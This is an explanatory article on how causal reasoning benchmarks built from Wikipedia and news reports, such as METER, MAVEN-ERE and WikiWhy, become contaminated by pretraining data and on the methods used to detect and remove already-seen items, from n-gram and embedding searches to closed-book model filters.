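# Removing already-seen items from causal reasoning benchmarks built on Wikipedia and news

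## Causal questions built from Wikipedia and news, and what it means for a model to have seen them

Researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, to compare language models. Benchmarks of causal reasoning ask why something happened, what followed from it, or what would have happened otherwise. Many draw on Wikipedia articles and news reports, which are plentiful and often describe one event causing another. The same texts go into pretraining data, the large body of text on which developers first train a model. A model may therefore answer correctly because it saw the answer in training, without reasoning from the text it was given.

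A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, source texts or answers appear in training data in a form that can raise scores. Decontamination means removing this overlap. A model developer can delete benchmark material from the training data. Benchmark makers seldom control what a company trains on, so they mostly delete questions from the benchmark instead.

### From a sentence to a question

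*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a causal question with a short text about Godflesh, an English industrial metal band. On its first North American tour, in 1991, the band missed the first concert "due to permit issues", made it to the second date in Brooklyn, and later had trouble with its drum machine. The question is why Godflesh missed the first concert, and the answer is the permit issues. The text is the passage, and together with the question, its answer options and the correct answer, it makes one item.

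The item is built from a cause-effect pair, two events that an annotator marked in the passage as cause and effect. Some datasets mark one trigger word per event, which here might be "issues" and "missed". Others mark a longer phrase, such as "permit issues" and "Godflesh missed the first concert". Trigger words alone make poor questions, so Li and colleagues had Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro expand each one into a short description of the event. They then put one event into a template ("Why does … happen?", "What does … lead to?"), had Gemini smooth the wording, and used the other event as the correct answer.

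Gemini also wrote four wrong options for each question. One contradicts the passage, one has no basis in it, one swaps cause and effect, and one is true but irrelevant. For the Godflesh question, the irrelevant option could be the failure of the drum machine. That would be a good distractor because the failure did ruin a concert, though not the first one. Human annotators edited and filtered the results.

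Each of the 4,145 passages in METER also has a question about a new action (an intervention) and one about a changed past (a counterfactual). Gemini wrote the answers to these, so no Wikipedia article contains them in that form. Gemini 3 Pro, answering without worked examples, scored 93.5% on the plain cause-and-effect questions, 81.9% on interventions and 73.1% on counterfactuals. Recall could explain part of this drop, but so could the ease of finding a stated cause in a short text.

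### Where the pairs come from

METER takes its pairs from four older datasets. For the earliest, EventStoryLine, Caselli and Vossen (2017, *The Event StoryLine Corpus*) collected news reports that appeared at different times but concern the same central event. *The Event Storyline Corpus* (Caselli and Vossen, 2024), a later catalogue entry, lists 258 documents on 22 topics, or about a dozen per topic. Li and colleagues took the word labelled "rising action" as the cause and the word labelled "falling action" as the effect. That is a loose reading, because one event can lead up to another in a story without causing it.

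*MAVEN-ERE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is much larger than EventStoryLine, with 57,992 causal relations against 4,584, drawn from 4,480 English Wikipedia articles. Its annotators labelled a relation CAUSE if the earlier event made the later one inevitable, and PRECONDITION if the later event would not have happened without the earlier one. They considered only pairs whose order in time allowed a causal link. Three annotators judged each document and the majority decided, with an average agreement of 69.5% on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance. METER draws only on the 10,617 relations labelled CAUSE. A strict annotator would call the Godflesh pair a precondition, because permit trouble does not make a missed concert inevitable when the papers may still arrive in time.

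*MECI* (Lai, Pouran Ben Veyseh and colleagues, 2022) covers event causality in English, Danish, Spanish, Turkish and Urdu. METER uses the English part, which consists of Wikipedia articles from five domains, including aviation accidents. The labels show which event is the cause and which is the effect. In a typical pair, taken from an account of a crash, "impact" is the cause and "destroyed" is the effect.

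Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2022) built *WIKIWHY* to test what a model already knows, "as opposed to whatever may be present in the context". They searched Wikipedia's "Good Articles", which have passed a review for verifiability and neutrality, for phrases such as "because", "due to" and "resulted in". Crowdworkers then extracted the cause and the effect and turned them into a why-question, which gave 9,406 entries on 11 topics. The workers had to add enough detail for each question to make sense alone, so "Why was the river diverted?" was not acceptable because it doesn't identify the river. METER uses these cause-and-effect pairs to test reading, although they were prepared for a test in which the model has no passage to read.

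Searching for connectives also finds pairs that are causal only in a loose sense. In one WikiWhy pair, the pterosaur Caulkicephalus had a rounded snout and "therefore" belongs in one of two families. The snout is the palaeontologists' reason for the classification, and no event caused another. If annotators marked a non-causal pair as causal, the item has a label error.

The fifth source, *CRAB* (Romanou, Montariol and colleagues, 2023), is not part of METER. It draws on 173 articles about 20 major news stories from the previous ten years, including Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. The researchers used GPT-3 to extract 384 events and formed 2,730 pairs, then asked seven crowdworkers per pair to score the causal link from 0 to 100. The workers agreed poorly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement), so experts re-judged the hardest 26.7% of pairs. Most pairs join events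 from different articles. Romanou and colleagues were concerned that models might remember the events, so they compared results on events from before and after January 2022, when their models' training data officially ended.

### Contextual, commonsense and formal questions

Li and colleagues sort causal questions by where the answer comes from. The answer to a contextual causal question, such as the one about Godflesh, is in the details of a given passage. A commonsense question requires general knowledge. For example, one question asks whether a man fell unconscious because an assailant struck him on the head or because the assailant took his wallet. Answering it requires knowledge of what blows to the head do, which no passage provides.

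A formal question includes all the rules and numbers needed to answer it. One example asks whether an alarm is more likely to ring than to stay silent. A husband sets the alarm with probability 77%, and it rings with probability 76% if he has set it and 26% if he has not. The chance of ringing is 0.77 × 0.76 + 0.23 × 0.26 ≈ 0.645, so the alarm is more likely to ring.

Memorization is only a small problem for formal questions of this sort. A model can't get 0.645 from anything it has read about husbands or alarm clocks, and anyone who suspects that the item itself has leaked can change the numbers. Commonsense questions are meant to test remembered knowledge, so only a leaked copy of the item would be unfair. Memorization is the biggest problem for contextual questions, because the answer is a particular true fact in a public text. A model can pick the permits by reading the passage carefully,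 or by remembering the tour and ignoring the passage, and it gets the same score either way.

An experiment in *METER* gives a rough idea of how much a model relies on the passage. Li and colleagues took Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and blocked the links in its first 24 layers through which the answer options draw on the relevant part of the passage. Accuracy on cause-and-effect questions fell from 82.7% to 57.9%, so the model does use the passage. But 57.9% is still nearly three times the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from memory, from wrong options that are easy to rule out, or from information that reached the answer by routes left open.

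### Exposure, memorisation and answerability

A model can have "seen" an item in three senses, which do not always occur together. Exposure means that the text was in the training data, whether or not the model retained any of it. Memorisation means that the model can reproduce or recognise a text or fact because it was trained on it. Answerability without the passage means that the model can answer the item correctly when the passage is withheld, whether from memory, general knowledge or luck.

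Some hypothetical models show the differences. One model saw the Godflesh article once in its training data, among trillions of other words. Given the first half of the permit sentence, it completes the sentence with an illness, and when asked the question, it picks the drum machine. This model was exposed to the article, but it neither memorised the sentence nor can answer the question. A second model has memorised the passage and can recite the whole paragraph about the tour from its opening words, but it still cannot answer the item when the question is worded differently from the passage.

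Another model's developer left out Wikipedia but included an interview in which a musician from the same tour tells the permit story. That model has memorised the fact without exposure to the passage. Memorisation always needs exposure to some text, but not necessarily the text from which the item was made. A last model was trained on no text about Godflesh. It gets the item right by reasoning that a British band on its first American tour needs papers to perform and that the other options are less likely. A model choosing at random would also answer about 829 of METER's 4,145 cause-and-effect questions correctly.

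Knowing that a model has seen an item is therefore weak evidence about whether the item is spoilt, and a correct answer without the passage doesn't reliably show that the model has seen it.

### Four things a model may have seen

The contents of the training data matter as much as whether the model retained them. There are at least four possibilities for the Godflesh item.

- The labelled item, with its question and marked answer. Li and colleagues have put their full dataset on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone gathering training text can pick it up. This is contamination in its plainest form. It has one peculiar symptom, which is that a model can learn the marked answer even where that answer is a label error.
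- The passage without the question. Wikipedia carries the permit sentence almost word for word. A model that retained it would know why the band missed the concert, though nothing would have told it which options the benchmark offers.
- A retelling of the event in other words. For news this is the normal case, given that EventStoryLine alone holds about a dozen reports per topic and CRAB eight or nine articles per story. Wikipedia is hardly different, since its editors are supposed to take their facts from published sources, and the Good Articles behind WikiWhy have passed a check on exactly that. Most such passages should therefore have at least one retelling somewhere. Half-remembered retellings can help too. In 1992 Godflesh again had to cancel American dates because of trouble entering the country, and a model that retained only this would answer the 1991 question correctly for the wrong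 reason.
- The general causal rule, here that foreign musicians without the right papers cannot perform. No single text carries it and no deletion would remove it. For Godflesh the rule supports a good guess. For the crashed aircraft, "impact" and "destroyed" hardly need a passage at all.

The first three are memories of a particular case, and the last is ordinary knowledge of the world. A benchmark of contextual questions has good reason to exclude such memories, but it needs ordinary knowledge, because a reader who did not know what permits are for would not understand the passage. METER's filter drops pairs that language models call causal without seeing the passage, so it does not distinguish memory of the tour from knowledge of permits.

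### Whether recalled knowledge should count

Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* that recall is a fault, though not everyone agrees. They reviewed 39 datasets and tasks and concluded that a model could probably solve many of them by retrieving what it knows about the subject. In their view, a good score on EventStoryLine or MAVEN-ERE, among others, does not show causal reasoning. They object partly to the form of the questions, because when there are few options to choose from, similar wording or order in time can give the answer away. They also object to the reliance on knowledge, which they consider necessary for causal reasoning, in people as well, but not sufficient. They have the same doubt about CLadder, a benchmark of formal questions, because its variables have real-world names and a model may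 simply remember which of two things causes the other.

Their most concrete evidence is a 2023 finding by Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised all or much of the Tübingen pairs, a collection of paired variables in which one is known to influence the other. Yang and colleagues conclude that nobody should test a model on an existing dataset without a guarantee that the dataset was absent from the pretraining data. Taken literally, this would rule out all five datasets described above for any model whose developer keeps its training text secret.

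Kıcıman and his co-authors drew a more favorable conclusion, treating recalled causal knowledge as useful in itself. Before a statistician can estimate an effect, someone, usually an expert in the field, has to say which variables could plausibly influence which. A model that can do this saves work, regardless of where it learned the answer. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, likewise thought that the models of that year could answer questions from existing causal knowledge "as combined domain experts", but could not yet discover new causal knowledge or support high-stakes decisions that need precision. Hassanzadeh, in *WikiCausal*, goes further and treats models' prior exposure to Wikipedia as a reason to use them to check causal pairs that software has extracted from it. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Causal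 Reasoning with Scientifically Validated Relationships*, ask about findings from economics and finance journals without supplying a passage, so a model can legitimately answer by remembering the finding.

Ho and colleagues tried to avoid the dispute by making explanation their main task: the model is given both a cause and its effect and asked why one leads to the other. In 2022, human judges accepted 66% of GPT-3's explanations in a sample of 50, and a typical failure only repeated that the cause led to the effect. Such failures suggest that the model had stored the relation but could not explain it. The percentage is dated because GPT-3 is several generations old, but the distinction between storing a causal relation and explaining it still holds.

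The two camps are partly talking about different uses. Someone who wants a stand-in for a domain expert should welcome recall. A contextual benchmark, however, is meant to test whether the model can work out what caused what in a document it has never seen, such as the hospital report at the start of Li and colleagues' paper. Remembering why Godflesh missed a concert is not evidence of that ability. For contextual questions, then, Yang and colleagues have the stronger argument wherever the model recalls the item, the passage or a retelling. Their objection is much weaker when the model recalls general causal rules, which a reader of a hospital report also needs.

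## Searching the training text for the benchmark

Anyone who has a model's training text can search it for the benchmark. Most companies keep their training text secret, so nearly all the evidence comes from open corpora, which are large collections of text that researchers have published for training.

### Wikipedia and news in open corpora

Many websites copy Wikipedia's articles, as its licence allows, so a developer who left out Wikipedia itself would still pick up much of its text from a web crawl. Some developers also add it on purpose. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) lists Wikipedia among the sources of Primus, a language model for cybersecurity. News is under copyright, but newspapers reprint the same agency reports, crawlers collect the copies, and some publishers have sold AI companies access to their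 archives.

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of such text an exact search can find. They made 46 terabytes of text searchable: The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes a copy of English Wikipedia; DCLM-baseline, a filtered selection from about a decade of web crawls; and three crawls from early 2025 by Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web.

Their method sorts every position in the text alphabetically by what follows it. All occurrences of a string then sit next to each other, and a program can count them by finding where the block starts and ends. The time this takes depends on the length of the string and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. Xu and colleagues store the sorted list in a compressed form called an FM-index, which biologists use to search genomes. The index is 44% of the size of the text, and a count takes between a fraction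 of a second and 25 seconds.

They then cut the entries of 24 benchmarks into pieces of 50 characters, starting a new piece at every word, and computed for each entry

η = (pieces that occur in the corpus at least once) / (all pieces).

They called an entry dirty if η was at least 80%, clean if it was under 20%, and suspicious in between. Two of the benchmarks have sources like METER's. SQuAD asks questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and CoQA uses passages from news, Wikipedia, stories and other sources. For both, they searched for the passages, not the questions.

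| Corpus | SQuAD passages dirty | CoQA passages dirty |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (text up to 2020) | 2.8% | 8.0% |
| DCLM-baseline (up to 2022) | 40.1% | 18.4% |
| Common Crawl, January 2025 | 2.7% | 7.4% |
| Common Crawl, February 2025 | 33.0% | 8.8% |

In the first figure for SQuAD, the search found only 2.8% of the paragraphs, even though they come from Wikipedia and the Pile contains English Wikipedia. The likely reason is that editors had changed the text. A METER passage averages 229 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 170 words, which gives about 165 pieces. Each piece spans eight or nine words, so changing one word stops about nine pieces from matching, and four well-spaced changes are enough to bring the share that match below 80%. Wikipedia's editors can easily make that many changes to a paragraph in the years between a benchmark and a crawl.

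New writing can hardly explain the jump from 2.7% to 33% between two crawls a few weeks apart, either. Presumably the February crawl included some pages, perhaps copies of SQuAD itself, that the January crawl missed. A low rate in one crawl is therefore poor evidence that the passages are absent from the training data of a model trained on several crawls.

### Matching runs of words

Most developers search for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For GPT-3, OpenAI counted a shared run of 13 words as contamination, and for GPT-4 a shared string of 50 characters, as Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) recount in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, set out a recent version, which they used to clear test questions out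 of a web corpus:

1. Break each test item into runs of 8 to 13 words and look for each run in the corpus.
2. Ignore any run that occurs more than 10,000 times, on the assumption that it is a common phrase.
3. Where a run matches, delete it along with up to 200 characters on each side, and split the document there.
4. Discard a document altogether if this splits it more than 10 times.

The Godflesh passage would match. Its permit sentence has 19 words from "Godflesh" to "Brooklyn", so it contains seven runs of 13 words. The first is "Godflesh missed the first concert due to permit issues though they made it". Wikipedia has nearly the same sentence, and one shared run is enough for a match. The procedure would cut that sentence out of the Wikipedia article, along with some text on either side, and keep the rest in two parts.

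The question "Why did the band Godflesh miss their first concert?" has nine words, so it contains no run of 13. It has two runs of eight, but neither is in the passage, which has "missed the" where the question has "miss their". Searching for shared runs would also fail to find a retelling. If a magazine wrote that the Birmingham group lost its opening night to missing paperwork, it would give away the answer without sharing even three consecutive words with the passage.

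The limit in step 2 matters especially for Wikipedia, because a sentence copied by several hundred websites cannot be distinguished from a common phrase by its count alone. Mizrahi and colleagues checked the matches by hand and found that they changed from benchmark text to common phrases at around 300 occurrences, so they set their limit far above that to be safe. A limit near 300 would have treated the most widely copied passages as common phrases, even though a model is most likely to remember those passages.

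Exact matching also finds copies only in the data that someone searches. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a fast tool that checks n-grams at regular intervals and examines the surrounding text only where it finds a match. The team used it on the data for midtraining, a late stage of pretraining. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found that the data for a later stage, reinforcement learning, contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports scores. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

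### Comparing meanings

Finding retellings requires searching by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 for unrelated texts. The searcher chooses a threshold and flags every training text whose cosine with a benchmark item is above it.

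The threshold is hard to choose. Yang, Chiang and colleagues found that no single value suited all the subjects of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A threshold of 0.8 worked for abstract algebra but missed rephrased sociology questions, while 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions. The Godflesh item would raise the same difficulty. The sentence about missing paperwork should score as similar to the passage, but so should any account of the band's cancelled American dates in 1992, which doesn't explain the missed 1991 concert.

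Weerawardhena and colleagues found that an embedding search can greatly overestimate overlap. Their search of Tülu 3, a general collection of training dialogues, found apparent matches for 28% of CyberMetric-500, a cybersecurity exam, but only 0.6% remained after a language model checked the matches. They attribute the difference partly to vocabulary that all texts in the field share.

The LLM decontaminator, which Yang, Chiang and colleagues introduced in 2023, is based on this second check. For each test item, an embedding search retrieves the k nearest training texts. A strong language model, GPT-4 in their case, then compares each text with the item and outputs True if it might be a rephrasing. To test the method, they built 200 pairs of MMLU questions, half of them random pairs and half a question with its paraphrase. The F1 scores below combine the share of flagged pairs that are paraphrases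 with the share of paraphrases that the method flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Method (2023, English paraphrases) | Algebra | Sociology | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 10 words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding search, English model | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 |
| Embedding search, multilingual model | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 |
| LLM decontaminator | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

The zeros are weak evidence against word matching, because a language model rewrote each question until word matching no longer flagged it. Plain embedding search did slightly better than the decontaminator on algebra and sociology but worse on US history, the subject closest to a Wikipedia or news passage. On Chinese translations, the decontaminator scored between 0.950 and 0.990, and the English embedding model scored at most 0.179. This advantage matters for Wikipedia, which often covers one event in many languages.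 But the test's non-matching pairs were random, which made them easy to reject, and few, if any, were near misses like the 1992 cancellations.

Later groups have kept the two stages and replaced the models. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for texts that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They searched 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training text, including 1% of the pretraining data, and used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. On 190 pairs the researchers had labelled by hand, it recognised at least 96% of the equivalent problems and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the others. It did worse when one problem was only part of the other, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems. A Wikipedia article that mentions the permit trouble in one sentence out of hundreds may be closer to this harder case.

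Together, all the usual filters, including the Olmo team's own, would have removed 10.87% of the duplicates this search found for CodeForces and 0.57% of those it found for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Both benchmarks consist of programming problems, so the rates for historical facts could be quite different.

The number of neighbours checked also affects how many duplicates a search finds. Only 28.4% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their nearest text, but 75.9% had one among the nearest hundred or so in each training set. In 2023 Yang, Chiang and colleagues checked only the nearest text when they searched FLAN, a large set of training examples, for MMLU questions. Their count of 76 rephrased questions, or 0.5% of the exam, is therefore probably too low.

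Training on paraphrases can raise scores. When the same group trained Llama 2 7B on rephrased MMLU questions for 16 passes, the model's MMLU score rose from 45.3% to 88.5%. Ordinary training runs don't repeat a benchmark like that. Spiesberger and colleagues used a more realistic rate of four paraphrases per 10,000 training examples and still measured gains of 10 to 11 percentage points on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. They measured these gains on items whose own paraphrases they had kept out of the training set.

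Developers also use embeddings to select training text that resembles benchmark questions. Mizrahi and colleagues rank web pages by their closeness to benchmarks' training questions and keep the top 10% of the text. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar ranking in its filter. Both use training questions rather than test questions as targets, but the selected text probably still contains more of the facts that benchmarks ask about.

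### Passages or questions

Searching for a Wikipedia-based item requires choosing which part of it to look for, and neither obvious choice works well.

Developers routinely train on Wikipedia, so a search of the training text that tolerates edits would find almost every Wikipedia passage in METER, and dropping the matches would leave hardly any of those items. An exact search would remove fewer items, leaving about 60% of SQuAD if the corpus were DCLM. But many of those passages would survive only because someone had since edited the paragraph, which has no bearing on whether a model has learned the facts in it. A match shows only that the passage was in the training text, so the benchmark would also lose items whose passages the model has not retained.

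Searching for the questions, by contrast, would pass practically all 4,145 of METER's cause-and-effect items as clean for a model from 2025, even though Wikipedia already contained the reason for the missed concert. Templates, Gemini and human editors produced the wording of the questions, so hardly any training text can have contained it before Li and colleagues published the dataset in 2026.

When a language model is the judge, its instructions determine what counts as a duplicate. The judge in the 2023 decontaminator looks for rephrasings of a test item, so it would not count an encyclopedia article as a duplicate of a question. Spiesberger and colleagues also count a training text as a duplicate if it supplies the insight needed to solve the item. Applied to factual questions, that rule would make the Godflesh article a duplicate and would again remove nearly every Wikipedia item.

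One of the matches in FLAN is borderline. One MMLU question is which meat is on a traditional Reuben sandwich. The training example is a short description of the sandwich, with corned beef among the ingredients, followed by the same question. Yang, Chiang and colleagues counted it as contamination, which seems right. Without the question, though, the example would be an ordinary paragraph of a kind that is common in every language model's training text.

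A better target may be the cause-effect pair itself. One could look for documents that contain both "Godflesh" and "permit", or ask a judge whether a text gives permit trouble as the reason for the missed concert. The index of Xu and colleagues is slow at finding two strings in the same document. Its predecessor, infini-gram, does this efficiently but needs far more storage. The search would find the Wikipedia article, so the number of other hits would be more useful. It would help to separate an obscure fact from one that hundreds of pages repeat, and a benchmark maker could drop the widely repeated facts first. The number of hits would still be only indirect evidence of what a model remembers. METER tested the models directly with a closed-book filter.

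### A shared literature in medicine

Medical benchmarks have the same problem. Each PubMedQA item comes from one article in PubMed, a database of medical research. The title supplies the question, the abstract without its conclusion is the passage, and the conclusion gives the answer. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to train two existing models further on medical papers and then test them on PubMedQA and other benchmarks. Their training pool held about 45 billion tokens of PubMed abstracts and full-text papers, so it could contain the source of any PubMedQA item. They applied three filters in turn.

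| Filter | Documents removed | Share of pool |
|---|---|---|
| Article is on the source list of PubMedQA or of BioASQ, a similar benchmark | 298,142 | 0.99% |
| Document shares a run of 13 words with any test item | 412,905 | 1.37% |
| Document is a near-copy of another in the pool | 96,318 | 0.32% |
| Total | 807,365 | 2.68% |

The first filter removed the listed source articles by their identifiers, so it needed no text matching. The second then removed even more documents. Some of these must be papers that reuse the wording of an abstract. Others probably share only a stock phrase of medical writing, since Zhao and colleagues mention no exemption for common phrases. The third filter splits documents into five-word runs and treats two documents as copies if they share at least 80% of the distinct runs found in either. It compares the documents with one another to remove duplicates, so it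 protects against contamination only indirectly.

None of the three would catch a review article that reports the same trial in different words. They also can't undo the effects of the models' earlier training. Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.2% on PubMedQA at the start, and nobody outside Meta can tell how much of that score came from training on the articles.

MedQA and MedMCQA can help show whether the leftovers matter, because their questions come from medical exams rather than PubMed articles. After the extra training, Llama had gained 4.9 points on MedQA, 4.1 on MedMCQA and 4.3 on PubMedQA. If leaked abstracts had driven the improvement, Llama should have gained more on PubMedQA than on the exams. The margin of error on PubMedQA is about two points, so this comparison could miss a small effect. A Wikipedia benchmark could include the same comparison, using passages from sources that no crawler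 has reached.

Other developers could also easily filter by identifier. Even if each of METER's 4,145 passages came from a different Wikipedia article, that would be less than 0.1% of the roughly seven million articles in English, so a developer could leave them all out and lose very little training text. Removing the overlap from the benchmark instead would destroy it. The benchmark's makers can't force developers to exclude the articles, but they could publish a list of their sources. Finding mirrors and retellings would require a separate search.

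### Leaks through publication

A new question may not stay out of training data for long after its release. Xu and colleagues found no dirty entries from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems published in 2021, in The Pile, but they found 0.2% in DCLM-baseline and 5.5% in the January 2025 crawl. The leaked copies usually include the answer. Across all benchmarks, 58% of the dirty entries in that crawl appeared with question and answer in the benchmark's own format, as did 82.6% of those in DCLM-baseline.

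Some copies come from websites and quizzes that reuse benchmark questions, and others from papers and blogs that quote an item as an example. Li and colleagues print the Godflesh passage in their paper with its question and answer, so a crawler can collect that item without accessing the dataset on GitHub.

People who assemble training sets also take benchmark items deliberately. Primus-Reasoning, a training set for cybersecurity models, draws on tasks from the CTIBench benchmark, as its makers state. Weerawardhena and colleagues found exact matches in it for 83.1% of the items in one CTIBench task. Yang, Chiang and colleagues found rephrased versions of 769 of the MATH benchmark's 5,000 test problems in MathInstruct, a training set for mathematics models. WikiWhy's question-answer pairs, published in 2022, would be an obvious starting point for anyone who wanted to train a model in causal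 reasoning.

Text search is better at finding leaked benchmark items than other forms of contamination. A finished item has its own wording, which nobody would write by chance, so a long match is strong evidence that the item leaked. Such a match also justifies dropping the item without having to decide what counts as knowledge of the world.

### When the training text is secret

Word matching and embedding search both require the training text. In 2023 Yang, Chiang and colleagues called detecting contamination without it an open problem. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models in METER's tests, outsiders can search only public crawls that the developers probably also used. Finding an item in those crawls makes exposure likely, but failing to find it is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen it, because the developer may also have trained on licensed archives, private data,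 or text written by another model.

Text written by models is a particular worry because a model that has read Wikipedia can retell it in words that no crawl contains. The 2023 decontaminator found paraphrases of 21 of HumanEval's 164 programming problems in CodeAlpaca, a training set generated by an OpenAI model. This search was possible only because CodeAlpaca is public. If a news article is behind a paywall and its publisher has licensed it to a developer, the public crawls may not contain it, leaving an outsider with nothing to search.

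## Asking models the question without the passage

A closed-book filter drops items that one or more language models answer correctly without the passage. Benchmark makers can run it on any model they can query, including models whose training text is secret. Unlike a text search, the filter tests what a model retained, but it cannot distinguish memory from general knowledge or a lucky guess.

### METER's filter

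METER, which appeared in April 2026, has an unusual filter, because Li and colleagues ran it before they had written any questions. The models judged bare cause-effect pairs, in a procedure with four steps:

1. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro has expanded the trigger words into event descriptions, an automatic check discards any description shorter than three tokens.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, each receive the two descriptions as "Event A" and "Event B", without the passage. The prompt asks whether there is a causal relationship between them and allows only "Yes" or "No".
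3. The pair stays only if all three models answer No, so a single Yes removes it.
4. Three human annotators check the remaining descriptions. If any one of them finds a description ambiguous, wrong or incomplete, the pair goes.

These steps removed "over 90%" of the initial pool and left 6,372 pairs. Annotators later edited and filtered the finished questions, which left 4,145. Li and colleagues don't separately report how many pairs the models called causal.

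Even the total is hard to reconcile with the sizes of the source datasets. If 6,372 pairs are less than a tenth of the pool, the pool held more than 63,720. But the CAUSE relations in MAVEN-ERE, the relations in EventStoryLine and the entries in WikiWhy total only 24,607, so the English part of MECI would have needed to supply more than 39,000. The 90% more likely includes MAVEN-ERE's PRECONDITION relations, which Li and colleagues never meant to use. With those, the three datasets hold 71,982 pairs, and 6,372 is just under 9% of that. If so, the length check, the models and the annotators together removed about three quarters of the eligible pairs, or somewhat more.

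The filter did not remove every pair that general knowledge would link. One remaining item comes from a news report on a heavyweight title fight between Wladimir Klitschko and Tony Thompson. It asks what caused the referee to stop the fight, and the correct answer is that Thompson could not recover after Klitschko knocked him down. Anyone who knows a little about boxing would connect a knockdown with a stoppage, yet all three models must have answered No for the pair to be kept. The same is true of Godflesh's permit trouble and its missed concert, if that pair went through the filter. The descriptions may have been vaguer than the final questions. The models may also have read "causal relationship" strictly, as MAVEN-ERE's annotators did when they separated causes from preconditions.

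### The filter it was based on

Li and colleagues modelled their filter on one in *SCOP* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a test of how language models read. SCOP checks both whether a model gets the answer right and whether it can find the sentences that support it. Its question-answering part reuses six older datasets, including SQuAD and NewsQA, which takes its passages from news reports.

The filter used two models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. When the answer was a phrase from the passage, Xiao and colleagues combined it with the question to make a yes-no question. For example, one SQuAD item asks when a Norman mercenary called Hervé served as a Byzantine general, and the answer is "in the 1050s". This would become "Did Hervé serve as a Byzantine general in the 1050s?" The researchers kept such items only if both models answered No. For multiple-choice items, they turned each option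 into a statement, asked the models to select the most sensible one, and kept the item only if both chose a wrong statement.

Xiao and colleagues report filtering out 33,827 of 37,023 questions, or 91%, and treat this as a measure of how much the models had memorised. That percentage overstates the filter's effect, because 37,023 is the combined original size of the six datasets, and the researchers had already set aside many questions of the wrong type for the test. About 40% of SQuAD's 5,928 questions seem to have passed that earlier selection. If so, the models were asked roughly 2,400 questions and 479 remained afterwards, so the filter removed about 80%. The figures for NewsQA give a similar result.

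Even 80% is high, and the form of the question may explain part of it. The correct answer to every merged question is Yes, so a model that tends to agree with plausible statements would appear to have memorised nearly everything. METER's filter has the same weakness, since annotators had marked every pair as causal. Adding a few questions whose correct answer is No would show how often the models agree regardless of the facts. Examples include whether Hervé served in the 1150s, or whether the failure of Godflesh's drum machine caused the band to miss the first concert. If a model answers Yes to these about as often as to the true versions, its answers are not evidence of memory.

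Xiao and colleagues also tested whether Llama did better on questions it could answer without the document. It found the right supporting sentences for 62.75% of such questions in HotpotQA, a Wikipedia-based dataset, and for 62.58% of the others. The gap was 2.0 points on a second dataset and 3.1 on a third. They took these results as a reason to filter, but with 500 to 600 unmemorised questions per dataset, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. The test was also poorly suited to the purpose because it scored only the choice of sentences, and remembering that the answer is "the 1050s" helps only a little in finding every sentence that supports it.

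### Filters that use the finished question

Other benchmark makers ask models the actual question, which avoids the bias towards Yes. Their rules differ mainly in how many models must answer correctly before they remove an item.

*HEUREKABENCH* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) drops a multiple-choice question only if GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both get it right. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can reach the findings of published cell biology papers by analysing the papers' data, so an answer from memory defeats the purpose, much as it does for a contextual causal question. The researchers generated two multiple-choice questions for each of 41 findings, which should have given 82. After the filter and a manual review, 50 remained, so the filter alone removed at most 39%.

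Panigrahi and colleagues also wrote open-ended questions, and dropped those for which both models' answers scored above 3 out of 5. This filter may have removed very few questions. Under the benchmark's grading instructions, only answers that cite evidence from the dataset get high marks, and a model answering from memory has no such evidence to cite. If they used the same instructions for filtering, even an answer that recalled the finding perfectly could hardly have scored above 3.

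*RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) tests how well AI systems reason over long documents, using 24 generated case files about invented crimes, medical incidents and financial frauds. It is especially useful for comparison because no model can have seen these files. The researchers gave GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash the questions without the files and dropped any question that at least two of the three answered correctly. This removed 190 of 1,604 questions, or 11.8%.

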